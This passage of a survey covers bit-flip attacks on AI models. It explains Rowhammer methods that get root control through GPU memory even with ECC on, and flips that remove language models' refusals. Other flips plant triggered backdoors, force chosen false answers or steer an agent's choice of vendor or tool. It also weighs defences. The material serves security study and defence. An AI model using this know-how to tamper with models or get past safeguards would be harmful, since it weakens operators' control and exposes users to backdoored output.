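In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) also look for single vulnerable bits, this time in the .gguf files that many people use to run models locally. They estimate how much flipping each bit would change the model's output, then check the candidates with gradients and test prompts.

*Invisible Hands* describes an attack that starts from a public model with the same architecture as the victim's. The attacker finds the layer that most changes the spread of the activations and looks there for large weights that receive large inputs. The attacker then flips the top bit of the weight at the same position in the victim's model. The attack uses neither gradients nor the victim's exact weights.

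| Attack | Models and number format | Flips | Effect | Knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttentionBreaker* | Models with billions of weights | 3 | Gibberish | Weights, gradients, sample data |
| *SBFA* | Several, including Qwen3-14B, at different precisions | 1 | Accuracy near zero | Weights, gradients, sample data |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen and DeepSeek, quantised files | 1 | Accuracy from 73.5% to 0% | Weights, gradients, test prompts |
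| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, floating point | 2 | Accuracy from 78% to 0% | Weights |
| Almalky and colleagues | Six models with 7–13 billion weights, 8-bit and 4-bit integers | Few | Degraded performance | Architecture, a related public model, public text |

In these attacks, researchers search a copy of the model for bits to flip and test the flips in software, so the evidence comes mainly from simulated faults. Yan and colleagues say they also flipped a bit in real memory over a remote connection. Whether that works depends on the hardware as well as the model.

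The average results are less dramatic than the headline result. Flips in the weights left average accuracy between 18% and 38%, depending on the part of the model. The average was 0% only for flips in the file's header and metadata, which probably stopped the file from loading. Flipping chosen bits still did much more damage than flipping random ones. The most damaging group left an average accuracy of 5.2%, compared with 57.3% for random flips.

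Galil and colleagues tested three language models on the same 50 mathematics problems. Nemotron Nano, which has 8 billion weights, scored 94% before tampering, 0% after 32 chosen sign flips, and 92% after 100 random ones. Qwen3-4B fell from 86% to 0% after 14 flips chosen from all its layers, but 30 flips chosen from only the first five blocks of layers barely affected it. An attacker who can't run the model would not know in advance whether choosing from all layers or only the first five blocks works better.

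Exponent flips were even more destructive. One chosen flip in each of the three models reduced it to 0%, and in one test a single random flip of a highest exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%.

The public model an attacker studies probably also has to share the victim's original training, not just its architecture. Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B have nearly the same architecture, but their super weights are in different positions because Meta trained them separately. Fine-tuning does not seem to move the critical weights much, and Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same positions in several base models and their chat versions.

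Users will quickly notice that a model attacked this way has stopped working, though the operator may not know the cause. After two sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept repeating the same sentence. *SilentStriker* (2025) also criticizes GenBFA as easy to notice, because the damaged model produces gibberish.

### Why a larger model is not necessarily safer

A larger network has more weights that can compensate for random damage, but it also gives an attacker more weights to choose from. When Hong and colleagues doubled the width of a network, the share of weights that were vulnerable stayed at about 50%, so their number grew with the network. An attacker looks for the most damaging flip, and adding harmless weights does not make that flip less damaging.

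The design of language models also spreads errors. Skip connections carry a damaged value to every later layer, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one. The KV cache can also preserve the damage. In one test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, used the damaged expert during prefill but not for the first few tokens of the reply. The reply was still gibberish from the start, probably because attention drew on cached values that the damaged expert had corrupted.

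The measurements do not show that larger networks are consistently harder to break. Galil and colleagues found no clear relation between size and vulnerability in five families of image classifiers, and the largest language model they tested took the fewest sign flips to break. Yan and colleagues report that smaller models are more vulnerable, but they tested only quantised versions of a few model families.

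A model's size helps protect it against random faults if only a few bits matter. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion stored bits, so a random flip is extremely unlikely to hit one particular weight. Size helps less if most weights are vulnerable to an exponent flip, because about one bit in sixteen is then dangerous.

How a model distributes its work may matter more than its size. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for super weights in several mixture-of-experts models by zeroing the most likely candidates. All the models could still write coherent text except Qwen3, where a single weight in each of three experts proved critical. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's training method makes its experts more specialized, but did not test this. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that open models commonly have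 a very small number of unusually important experts, so a model that still works after losing one weight may fail after losing a whole expert.

The two sign flips that broke Qwen3-30B-A3B were in two of the three experts that Wesel had identified. Their effect may therefore reflect a weakness of this model family, and other mixture-of-experts models may take more flips to break.

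## Causing bit flips in real memory

Researchers can flip any bit in a simulation, but an attacker on a real machine can flip only the bits that the hardware allows. The main way to flip bits without physical access to the machine is Rowhammer, which needs only a program that reads memory very quickly.

### How Rowhammer disturbs neighbouring rows

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a memory cell's capacitor. The cells are arranged in rows, and the rows are grouped into banks. To read any part of a row, the chip activates the whole row and copies it into a buffer. Each bank has one buffer, so the chip must close the active row before it can activate another in the same bank. The charge slowly leaks, so the chip refreshes every row at regular intervals.

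Each activation slightly increases the leakage in neighbouring rows. Normally this makes no difference. But if a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby may lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. The next refresh writes the wrong value back, and the error remains until a program overwrites it. The attacker's program never accesses the damaged row, so ordinary memory permissions don't prevent the attack.

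Newer memory has smaller cells, packed more tightly, and tends to need fewer activations. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite minimums of about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for the low-power LPDDR4. For the graphics memory of NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card, they measured 12,300. This card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, so the attacker has to activate a row on average once every

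23 ms / 12,300 ≈ 1.9 microseconds

The memory can activate a row about every 0.045 microseconds, which is more than fast enough for the attack. But the processor normally serves repeated reads from its cache, so the attacker must force each read to reach the memory. Recent memory chips also detect unusually busy rows and refresh their neighbours early, a defence called Target Row Refresh. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers evade it by activating decoy rows as well.

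### Getting a weight onto a weak cell

Which cells are weak depends on small variations in manufacturing, and the attacker can't choose them. A given cell also tends to flip in only one direction, because hammering drains its charge. To damage a network, the attacker therefore has to bring a suitable weight to the weak cell:

1. The attacker hammers their own memory to find out which cells flip and in which direction.
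2. They release the piece of memory that contains a useful cell just before the victim's program asks for memory, so that the system stores the victim's weights there.
3. They hammer the neighbouring rows, which they still control.

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) was the first full attack of this kind on network weights in CPU memory. It targeted quantised networks, which usually survive a single flip, so it needed a chain of flips in different parts of memory. A search that considers only the network may choose bits that the hardware can't flip, so *DeepHammer* searched only for bits that the attacker could place on known weak cells. On real machines, it reduced several networks to random guessing within minutes.

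### One flip in graphics memory

Most large networks run on GPUs, which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. A read from this memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, four to five times as long as on a CPU. One thread could not activate rows fast enough to flip bits, so Lin and colleagues used many threads in parallel.

To tamper with the memory, the researchers also needed to know which addresses shared a bank. NVIDIA does not disclose this, so they used a timing side channel to find out. Reading from two rows of the same bank takes longer, because the bank has to close one row before it opens the other. At first the timings overlapped. Pairs in the same bank took 360–380 nanoseconds, but other pairs took 320–370, because some memory chips are further from the processor core. The two groups separated clearly once the researchers compared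 only addresses that took about equally long to read on their own.

Lin and colleagues found eight bit flips in four memory banks after hammering each bank for about 30 hours. Six changed a 0 to a 1, the direction that can make a floating-point weight enormous. The researchers tried four of these six on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two flips fell on the highest exponent bit and reduced every network's accuracy to about 0.1% or less; ResNet-50 had started at 80.3%. The other two fell on mantissa bits and had almost no effect.

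The attacker also needs some luck with which weight the flip hits. Lin and colleagues moved each network to as many as 50 different positions in memory, so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. For one of the two destructive flips, the networks had on average lost 20% of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. None of the flips fell on the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

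The experiment assumed that the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU and used a memory manager that immediately reuses released memory. Lin and colleagues did not test the attack with NVIDIA's standard memory allocator, which waits longer before reusing memory.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Three attacks published in 2026 target page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations, and so determines which memory the program can reach. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in graphics memory, where Rowhammer can alter them.

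If a bit flip changes the location stored in a page table, the program's address points to a different place in memory. The attacker arranges for that place to be another of their own page tables. They can then edit that table with ordinary writes and give their program access to any part of the graphics memory.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found 34 bit flips in six banks of an RTX A6000, nine of which were suitable for this attack. With a suitable flip, they took control of the graphics memory in 17 seconds on average. They could then read another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0% by altering a single branch in the code of NVIDIA's mathematics library. This changed no weights, so an operator who compared only the weights with the originals would have found nothing wrong.

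In *GDDRHammer* (2026), Hu, Brown and colleagues examined how common the fault is. They hammered weak rows from both sides and timed the activations to avoid Target Row Refresh. Of 17 RTX A6000 cards, 16 had flips, ranging from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte and averaging 1,032. The method from *GPUHammer* produced an average of 44 on the same cards. About 9% of the flips could be used to attack page tables. Once a usable flip was known, the attack took an average of 63 seconds to gain read and write access to all GPU and CPU memory.

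The third attack, from *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), alters a higher level of the page tables for the same purpose. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that it caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on a second card.

*GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* reach the CPU's memory by changing a page table entry to point there. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the CPU memory that a device can access, blocks this step, but the attacker would still control the graphics memory, including any weights in it. *GPUBreach* works even with the IOMMU on. It corrupts data that the GPU legitimately shares with NVIDIA's driver, which triggers bugs in the driver and gives the attacker a root shell, with full administrator control. According to heise online's article on *GPUBreach*, *GDDRHammer* did not go as far as a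 root shell. However, an attacker who can write to all of the CPU's memory can take over the machine anyway.

### What error correction stops

Error-correcting code (ECC) is an optional setting on these workstation cards. The card stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to repair one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips in the same 16 bytes can look like a single flip of a different bit. The card then changes the wrong bit and continues with corrupted data.

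ECC stopped all four attacks described so far, because their flips were too sparse for two to occur close together. It takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the RTX A6000's 48 gigabytes, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3–10% on machine-learning tasks. Many operators run without ECC to avoid this overhead. While working on *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

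*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC by producing far more flips. It spends much more of its time activating the rows next to the target, which earlier attacks had activated only as often as the decoy rows. On four card models with ECC off, it caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, close to the worst rates for CPU memory.

The paper's headline figure, up to 23,500 times as many flips as *GPUHammer*, comes from comparing results on an RTX A5000 with earlier results on an RTX A6000. When the researchers ran both methods on the same cards, they got between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. That was still enough for some flips to fall close together. Across the four cards, they found 387 groups of 16 bytes with two flips and two groups with three.

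The researchers could test ECC only on their own RTX A6000, because the provider of the other three cards didn't let them turn it on. ECC hides single flips from the attacker as well as the victim, but the attacker could detect them by timing, since a program that normally ran for 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 when the card corrected an error. Hammering four banks for about a day each produced 94 double flips and one triple flip.

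Each double flip shuts the GPU down until someone resets it, and one occurred about every 1.02 hours. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, as the researchers assume for a cloud server, the GPU is unavailable for

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23% of the time

Double flips can also give the attacker control of the machine. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one, and the attacker can use the altered page table in that time. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in suitable positions, but the researchers could use them to gain administrator control only with the IOMMU off. The triple flip caused no shutdown, so they could use the method from *GPUBreach* with the IOMMU on. The evidence that an attacker can defeat both defences at once comes from this single triple flip on one card. Finding suitable flips without setting off a shutdown took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

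| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker gained | With ECC on | With the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Ruined classifiers | Stopped | No effect |
| *GeForge* | 18 | GPU and CPU memory | Stopped | GPU memory only |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Administrator control | Stopped | Administrator control |
| *GDDRHammer* | 758 | GPU and CPU memory | Stopped | GPU memory only |
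| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | Administrator control | Administrator control | Administrator control, but only through the triple flip if ECC is also on |

These flip counts are only a rough guide to each method's strength because they come from different cards, and *GDDRHammer* found a 17-fold difference even between cards of the same model.

### Which GPUs are vulnerable

The published attacks have caused bit flips in five card models: the RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. All belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, from the early 2020s, and use GDDR6 graphics memory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that *GPUThor* gains administrator control on four of the five models with ECC enabled, but the *GPUThor* paper demonstrates this only on the RTX A6000.

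*GPUThor* caused no flips on the A10 or the laptop version of the RTX 3080, which are also Ampere cards, or on newer models such as the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. *GDDRHammer* found none on eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. Large data centres mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Tests on two such GPUs, the A30 and A100, also found no flips.

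A card that shows no flips under one method may still be vulnerable to a better one. On the RTX A4500, *GPUHammer*'s method caused 19 flips and *GPUThor*'s caused 18,756. HBM is also vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2, an older version, flipped after about 20,000 activations. The H100 and later data-centre GPUs have ECC inside the memory chips, which would probably hide single flips, and none of these papers reports a successful attack on those GPUs.

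In July 2025, after *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. It issued a new notice on 21 August 2026 in response to *GPUThor*. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors, and restricting untrusted programs. Monitoring can help because hammering with ECC on produces a surge of corrected errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

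Many desktop and laptop cards have no ECC to turn on, and the *GPUBreach* researchers told The Hacker News that they knew of no defence for these cards. A lasting solution would be memory that counts the activations of each row and refreshes its neighbours before any cell can flip. The DDR5 standard for CPU memory includes such a scheme, but it would have to be built into future graphics memory.

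### Reading weights with the same fault

Rowhammer can also reveal data, because whether a weak cell flips depends partly on the bits stored in nearby cells. An attacker can place their own data in the weak cell, next to the victim's data, and hammer. If the cell flips more easily when its neighbour holds a 1, whether it flips reveals the neighbour's value without changing that value.

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2022) used this to copy networks from CPU memory. They recovered only some of the bits in each weight, then trained a substitute network whose weights had to agree with those bits. For residual networks such as ResNet-18, the substitutes reached more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers also used the substitutes to create altered images that fooled the original network.

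Comparing the victim's weights with the originals would not reveal this attack. *GPUHammer* found that flips in graphics memory also depend on neighbouring data. A similar attack might therefore work there, but Lin and colleagues did not try one. An attacker who controls the page tables doesn't need such an attack, since they can read the weights directly.

### Lasers, voltage and electromagnetic pulses

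Someone with physical access to a device can cause faults by other means. A focused laser can change a bit at a chosen spot on an exposed chip, while a brief drop in the supply voltage or an electromagnetic pulse can make the processor miscalculate or skip an instruction. These methods mainly threaten embedded devices, such as cameras and sensors, that an attacker can take away and open.

Disturbing the clock signal that paces a chip has a similar effect. In *Imperceptible Misclassification Attack on Deep Learning Accelerator by Glitch Injection* (2020), Liu, Chang and colleagues tried this on nine ImageNet classifiers running on a programmable chip. Disturbing 10% of the clock cycles used for computation made eight of the nine networks misclassify more than 98% of images. The attack required no knowledge of the networks. The faults changed intermediate results but not the stored weights,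 so the networks worked normally again as soon as the disturbance stopped.

### How practical the attacks are

Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls such attacks "largely theoretical". heise online notes that Google paid only $600 for the discovery of *GPUBreach*, compared with up to $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser, and concludes that Google sees little danger. The reward is weak evidence, because its size may reflect how much Google itself relies on the affected cards.

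Attacking another customer's weights this way would be difficult. The two customers' data must share a memory bank, but some data-centre GPUs can divide their memory between customers to prevent this, and other services give each customer a whole GPU. Even on a shared card, an attacker may have few weak cells to use. *GPUHammer* found only eight, and not all of them were useful. In simulations by Rakin and colleagues, breaking a quantised ResNet-50 took 11 particular flips, and an attacker with so few weak cells would be very unlikely to find one for each flip.

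*GPUThor* largely removes the shortage of flips on the affected cards. It found about one new flip per second on the RTX A5000. With ECC off, it gained administrator control on each of the four cards in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes, including the search for a suitable flip. *GPUHammer*'s method needed almost 22 hours on the RTX A6000.

The attacks on page tables also need far less precision than attacks on weights. After one suitable flip, the attacker can set any weight to any value with an ordinary write. Many simulated attacks assume that the attacker can change whichever bits they choose, and page-table attacks make this assumption realistic on a vulnerable machine. The attacker does not need to share the GPU with another customer. On a workstation, an attack could start from any program that can run code on the GPU, even without administrator rights.

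An attacker with this much control could also copy the model, read users' prompts or replace the software. Altering a few weights in memory has the advantage of leaving the model file on disk unchanged, but the alteration disappears when the operator reloads the model.

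## Bit flips that produce a chosen behaviour

An attacker who wants an altered model to stay in use must change one behaviour and leave the rest intact. Suitable bits are harder to find than bits that ruin the model, because each flip must bring the model closer to the attacker's goal without doing much other damage.

### An objective with two parts

The searches that ruin a model look for flips that raise its loss on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack instead looks for flips that minimize

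loss on the attacker's target + λ × loss on normal data

using at most n flips. The first term is small when the model does what the attacker wants, and the second is small when it still handles other inputs correctly. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding side effects. Suppose the search has to choose between two flips (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Loss on target | Loss on normal data | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 0.1 |
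|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Flip B | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.03 |

The attacker picks flip B when λ = 1 and flip A when λ = 0.1. Flip A gets closer to the target but does so much damage that users would probably notice.

The limit n reflects how hard it is to flip bits in real memory. If each chosen bit had an independent 90% chance of matching a usable weak cell, an attack that needs one flip would be possible 90% of the time, one that needs ten flips 35% of the time, and one that needs 84 flips about once in 7,000 attempts.

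### Backdoors in image classifiers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For an image classifier, the trigger might be a small pattern that makes the network assign any image to the same class. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, but they can also add one by flipping bits in a trained network after its operator has tested it.

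Rakin and colleagues had earlier used a gradient search to break quantised classifiers, and in *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan, 2019) they adapted the idea to backdoors. They looked for neurons with a strong influence on the target class and designed a trigger that made those neurons produce large outputs. In a ResNet-18 with 88 million weight bits, flipping 84 bits was enough to send 92% of CIFAR-10 test images to the target class when the trigger was present, while accuracy without the trigger stayed close to the original network's. ProFlip (2021) needed only about ten flips, according to a comparison in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

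Li and colleagues' attack, OneFlip, needs only one bit flip in a network with 32-bit weights. It targets the final layer, where each neuron computes the score for one class. In their illustration, the flip changes a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. For an ordinary image, the input to this weight is about 0.1, so the flip raises the class's score by only 0.075. The trigger raises the input to 10, so the weight adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score, which is enough to give that class the highest score. OneFlip chooses the flip first and then computes a trigger to suit it, whereas earlier methods usually started with a trigger and searched for bits to match.

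Across four image datasets, OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the result to quantised classifiers, with an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss that rounds to zero.

The attacker needs the network's weights, some sample images and a program on the victim's machine, and must also be able to send the classifier images containing the trigger. CISO2CISO reports that the researchers demonstrated OneFlip on DDR3 and DDR4 memory. However, the artifact from Li and colleagues reproduces the success rates by changing a bit in software, so these rates do not include the chance that Rowhammer fails to flip the right bit. An attacker may not need full knowledge of the weights. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, describes a backdoor attack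 that needs only partial knowledge of the network but requires several flips.

### Language models that stop refusing

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that flipping 5 to 25 bits could largely remove this behaviour, so that a user doesn't need a special prompt to get a harmful reply. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 159 harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to judge the replies. On average, the share of harmful replies rose from 9.1% to 89.6%, while accuracy on eight ordinary tests fell by 2.3 percentage points.

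The automatic classifier may overstate the success rate. When Coalson and colleagues tried a simpler bit-flip attack, the model often agreed to a request and then repeated the same word, yet the classifier counted many of these replies as harmful. They saw this failure only occasionally with PrisonBreak.

Larger models were not consistently harder to alter. The type of safety training seemed to matter slightly more than size. The three Vicuna models, which had learned only from example replies, took 5 to 20 bit flips, while models also trained on preferences took 13 to 25.

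An attacker who lacks the exact weights can look for bits in a related model and flip the same positions in the target:

| Relation between the two models | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before its final stage of training | 8.2% | 70.4% |
| Same original training, different fine-tuning | 1.3% | 49.1% |
| Same architecture, different original training | 18.2% | 19.5% |
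| Same family, different size | 13.8% | 16.4% |

In the last two rows, the flips had almost no effect. Keeping fine-tuned weights secret therefore gives limited protection if the model they came from is public.

Coalson and colleagues also carried out the attack with Rowhammer on an RTX A6000 graphics card. They found only ten weak cells, two of them useful, but reused those two to make 19 to 25 flips. The server temporarily moved idle models out of graphics memory, so the attacker could place a different weight in the same cell each time. Five models then gave harmful replies to 69–91% of the requests and lost an average of 3.3 points of accuracy. A shortage of weak cells therefore does not always prevent an attack that needs many flips. However, the experiment assumed that the attacker and victim shared the card, that ECC was off, and that the server immediately reused released memory.

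The altered models may still recognize harmful requests. In one model, the internal signal associated with refusal stayed almost as strong as it was before the bit flips. The researchers suggest that the flips strengthen the model's tendency to answer, whereas someone who has the weights can remove the refusal signal directly.

Simple defences worked until the attacker took them into account. On three models, limiting every weight to its layer's original range reduced the attack's average success rate from 87.2% to 9.6%, but choosing flips that stayed within that range raised it again to 70.2%. On another set of three models, adding an instruction to consider the user's intention lowered the rate to 7.8%, but searching for flips with that instruction in place brought it back up to 88.7%.

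### A false answer to a particular question

TFL, an attack by Guo and colleagues, made three language models give specific false answers chosen by the attacker. It needed 3 to 14 bit flips and worked in both 8-bit integer and bfloat16 formats. The researchers tested only two questions, which asked for the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. After the flips, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo.

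Plausible false answers took fewer flips. On Qwen3-8B, "William Henry Harrison" needed one flip, while the unrelated name "Sakiko" needed eight. The loss on the target explains the difference. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

typical probability per token = e^(−loss)

The initial loss was 7.50 for Harrison, a probability of about 1 in 1,800, and 15.39 for Sakiko, about 1 in 4.8 million. A flip therefore has to change the model much less to make it answer Harrison. Forcing unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips, compared with four for plausible answers, and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

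Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but their main results do not include scores for the unaltered models. They list scores for the same models after PrisonBreak, which allow a rough comparison. In the 8-bit versions, accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 36–52% after TFL and 61–71% after PrisonBreak. If the scores are comparable, TFL lowered each model's accuracy on this test by at least 19 percentage points, unless PrisonBreak had raised it. Qwen3-8B scored higher on mathematics after TFL (81%) than after PrisonBreak (72%).

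The paper describes a Rowhammer set-up with two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules and reports about 5.5 million bits in them that could flip. But the 14-billion-parameter model needs about 28 gigabytes in bfloat16, and the other two need about 16 each, so none of the three would fit whole in this memory. The success figures are therefore better evidence about the models than about attacks on real machines.

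### Steering an agent's choices

In an AI agent, an attacker can alter the output of an intermediate stage as well as the final answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack, Flip-Agent, in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*. They used the two-part objective with λ = 1 and a limit of 50 flips, and measured damage to normal behaviour by comparing the altered model's outputs with the original model's. Additional terms made the model pay more attention to the trigger and kept its output in a format that the agent's next stage could process.

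The trigger can be an ordinary word. In a shopping task, "sneakers" might make the agent recommend a particular brand, so customers activate the backdoor without any input from the attacker. The trigger may also appear in search results that the agent reads later. A third version makes the agent use the attacker's preferred tool or shopping platform but leaves its final answer unchanged, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

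Wang and colleagues tested six 8-bit models in each setting:

| What sets off the change | What changes | Success rate | Other outputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the user's request | Recommended vendor | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% |
| Word in material the agent reads | Recommended vendor | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% |
| Word in the input to a stage | Tool the agent uses | 67.3–100% | 90–98% |

For the tool attack, the last column is the share of tasks in which the final answer stayed the same with or without the trigger.

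Words in retrieved material were less reliable triggers, probably because they made up a smaller part of a much longer input. Flip-Agent usually did much better than three older methods, but those methods were designed for image models and normally optimize the trigger, which the experiment did not allow.

Wang and colleagues changed the bits in software and assumed that the attacker knew the model's weights and the agent's workflow. When they protected the 100 bits that Flip-Agent was most likely to choose, the attack on users' requests still succeeded more than 90% of the time, which means that many other combinations of flips must work about as well.

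### Replies that continue to the length limit

A language model normally ends its reply by producing a special end token. In mixture-of-experts models, a few experts run much more often for this token than for other tokens. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) flips bits in the router so that it stops selecting these experts. The model then tends to keep writing, often repeating itself, until it reaches the maximum reply length.

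If a 50-token reply grows to 1,024 tokens, the limit in these experiments, the customer pays for about 20 times as much output. The server also spends about 20 times as long on decoding, which leaves less capacity for other users, so altering the weights reduces the service's availability.

The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912% in reply length, comes from disabling experts directly in software. Bit flips had less consistent effects. The researchers flipped three bits for each expert they targeted, and their broader version of the attack gave these results on a news classification test:

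| Model | Experts targeted | Increase in reply length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 556% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Mixtral | 37 | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 131% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |

The percentages look extreme because the normal reply is only a few tokens long. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also largely lost the ability to write coherent text, so its result is closer to the general damage an untargeted attack causes. GPT-OSS-20B kept its accuracy on news, but its score for dialogue summaries fell from 0.199 to 0.065, where 1 is a perfect word match.

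Lin and colleagues did not flip these bits in real memory. Lowering the maximum reply length would reduce the computation each request uses, but it would also cut off legitimate long answers and leave the altered router in place.

### Flips in cached data

An attacker can also change the KV cache instead of the weights. *CacheTrap* (2025) flips one bit there to produce a targeted effect, without needing the model's weights, training data or gradients. The paper reports no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, CacheTrap used Rowhammer on a graphics card to change how the model classified a single request.

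Yamamoto and Matsuura studied the blocks that prefix caching shares between requests, such as those for a common system prompt. A bit flip in such a block affects every later request that reads it. They simulated this by changing single bits in the stored values of two 8-billion-parameter models.

In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, only about 7% of the flips made all the replies incoherent or repetitive, mostly when they hit the highest exponent bit. Many others changed some replies without making them look broken. In one example, a description of an atom listed oxygen instead of helium. The attacker doesn't choose such changes, and many affect only the wording, so this attack is less precise than TFL or Flip-Agent.

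The effect was confined to requests that used the damaged block. In 120 trials, requests with a different opening gave exactly the same replies as before. The damage also didn't fade over the next 100 requests. For a flip in the highest mantissa bit, 52% of Qwen3-8B's later replies differed from the originals, so the expected number of altered replies after N requests is about

0.52 × N

A thousand requests would include about 520 altered replies if the block stayed in the cache.

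Comparing the weights with a trusted copy doesn't detect bit flips in the key-value cache, because the weights are still correct. The hash that vLLM uses to find a matching prefix doesn't detect them either, since it covers the prompt's tokens and not the stored keys and values. The cache also has no original file to compare it with, because the server creates its contents while handling requests.

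Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore propose taking a fingerprint of the numbers themselves:

1. When a block is complete, the server computes a hash of its keys and values in every layer and stores the result.
2. Before reusing the block, the server computes the hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the prompt.

The hash check caught all 120 flips in testing and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. Damage from a flip between checks would be limited to one batch of requests. But a flip can still do harm if it happens after the check and before the graphics processor reads the block, or if another request uses a new block before the server has stored that block's hash.

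The check did not measurably slow down the test machine, but that machine handled one request at a time and its two processors shared the same memory. On a server with a separate graphics card, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB per block to the main processor. A 2,000-token system prompt has 125 blocks of 16 tokens, so every request that reused it would copy about 281 MiB. Hashing on the graphics card would avoid this transfer.

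The researchers sent the vLLM developers a patch in April 2026, but the developers declined it because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can flip a bit in a chosen shared block. An attacker would have to find the block in memory and move it onto a suitable weak cell while the block is still in use.

### Targets, requirements and side effects

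| Attack | Target | Flips | Simulated or real memory | Knowledge needed | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TBT* | Class of images with a trigger | 84 | Simulated | Weights, sample images | Accuracy about the same |
| Li and colleagues (OneFlip) | Class of images with a trigger | 1 | Success rates simulated; reported demonstrations on DDR3 and DDR4 | Weights, sample images | Accuracy 0.06% lower on average |
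| Coalson and colleagues (PrisonBreak) | Refusals | 5–25 | Both | Weights of the model or a close relative | Accuracy 2.3 points lower on average in simulation, 3.3 in real memory |
| Guo and colleagues (TFL) | Answers to two questions | 3–14 | Mainly simulated | Weights | Apparently a substantial loss of general knowledge |
| Wang and colleagues (Flip-Agent) | Agent's choice of vendor or tool | Up to 50 | Simulated | Weights and workflow | 75–100% of other outputs unchanged |
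| Lin and colleagues (Groundhog) | End of the reply | 3 per expert | Simulated | Weights | From little change to incoherent text |
| *CacheTrap* | Classification of one request | 1 | Real | No weights, data or gradients | No loss reported |
| Yamamoto and Matsuura | Replies that reuse a cache block, with no control over the change | 1 | Simulated | Location of the block | None for requests that don't use the block |

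## Editing neurons in a model whose weights are available

An attacker who has the model file, whether a public release or a stolen copy, can set any weight to any value without needing Rowhammer or a weak memory cell. Some attackers edit the file for their own use, usually to stop the model from refusing requests. Others distribute the altered file, perhaps as an improved version of a well-known model, and need the change to go unnoticed.

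### Backdoors written by hand

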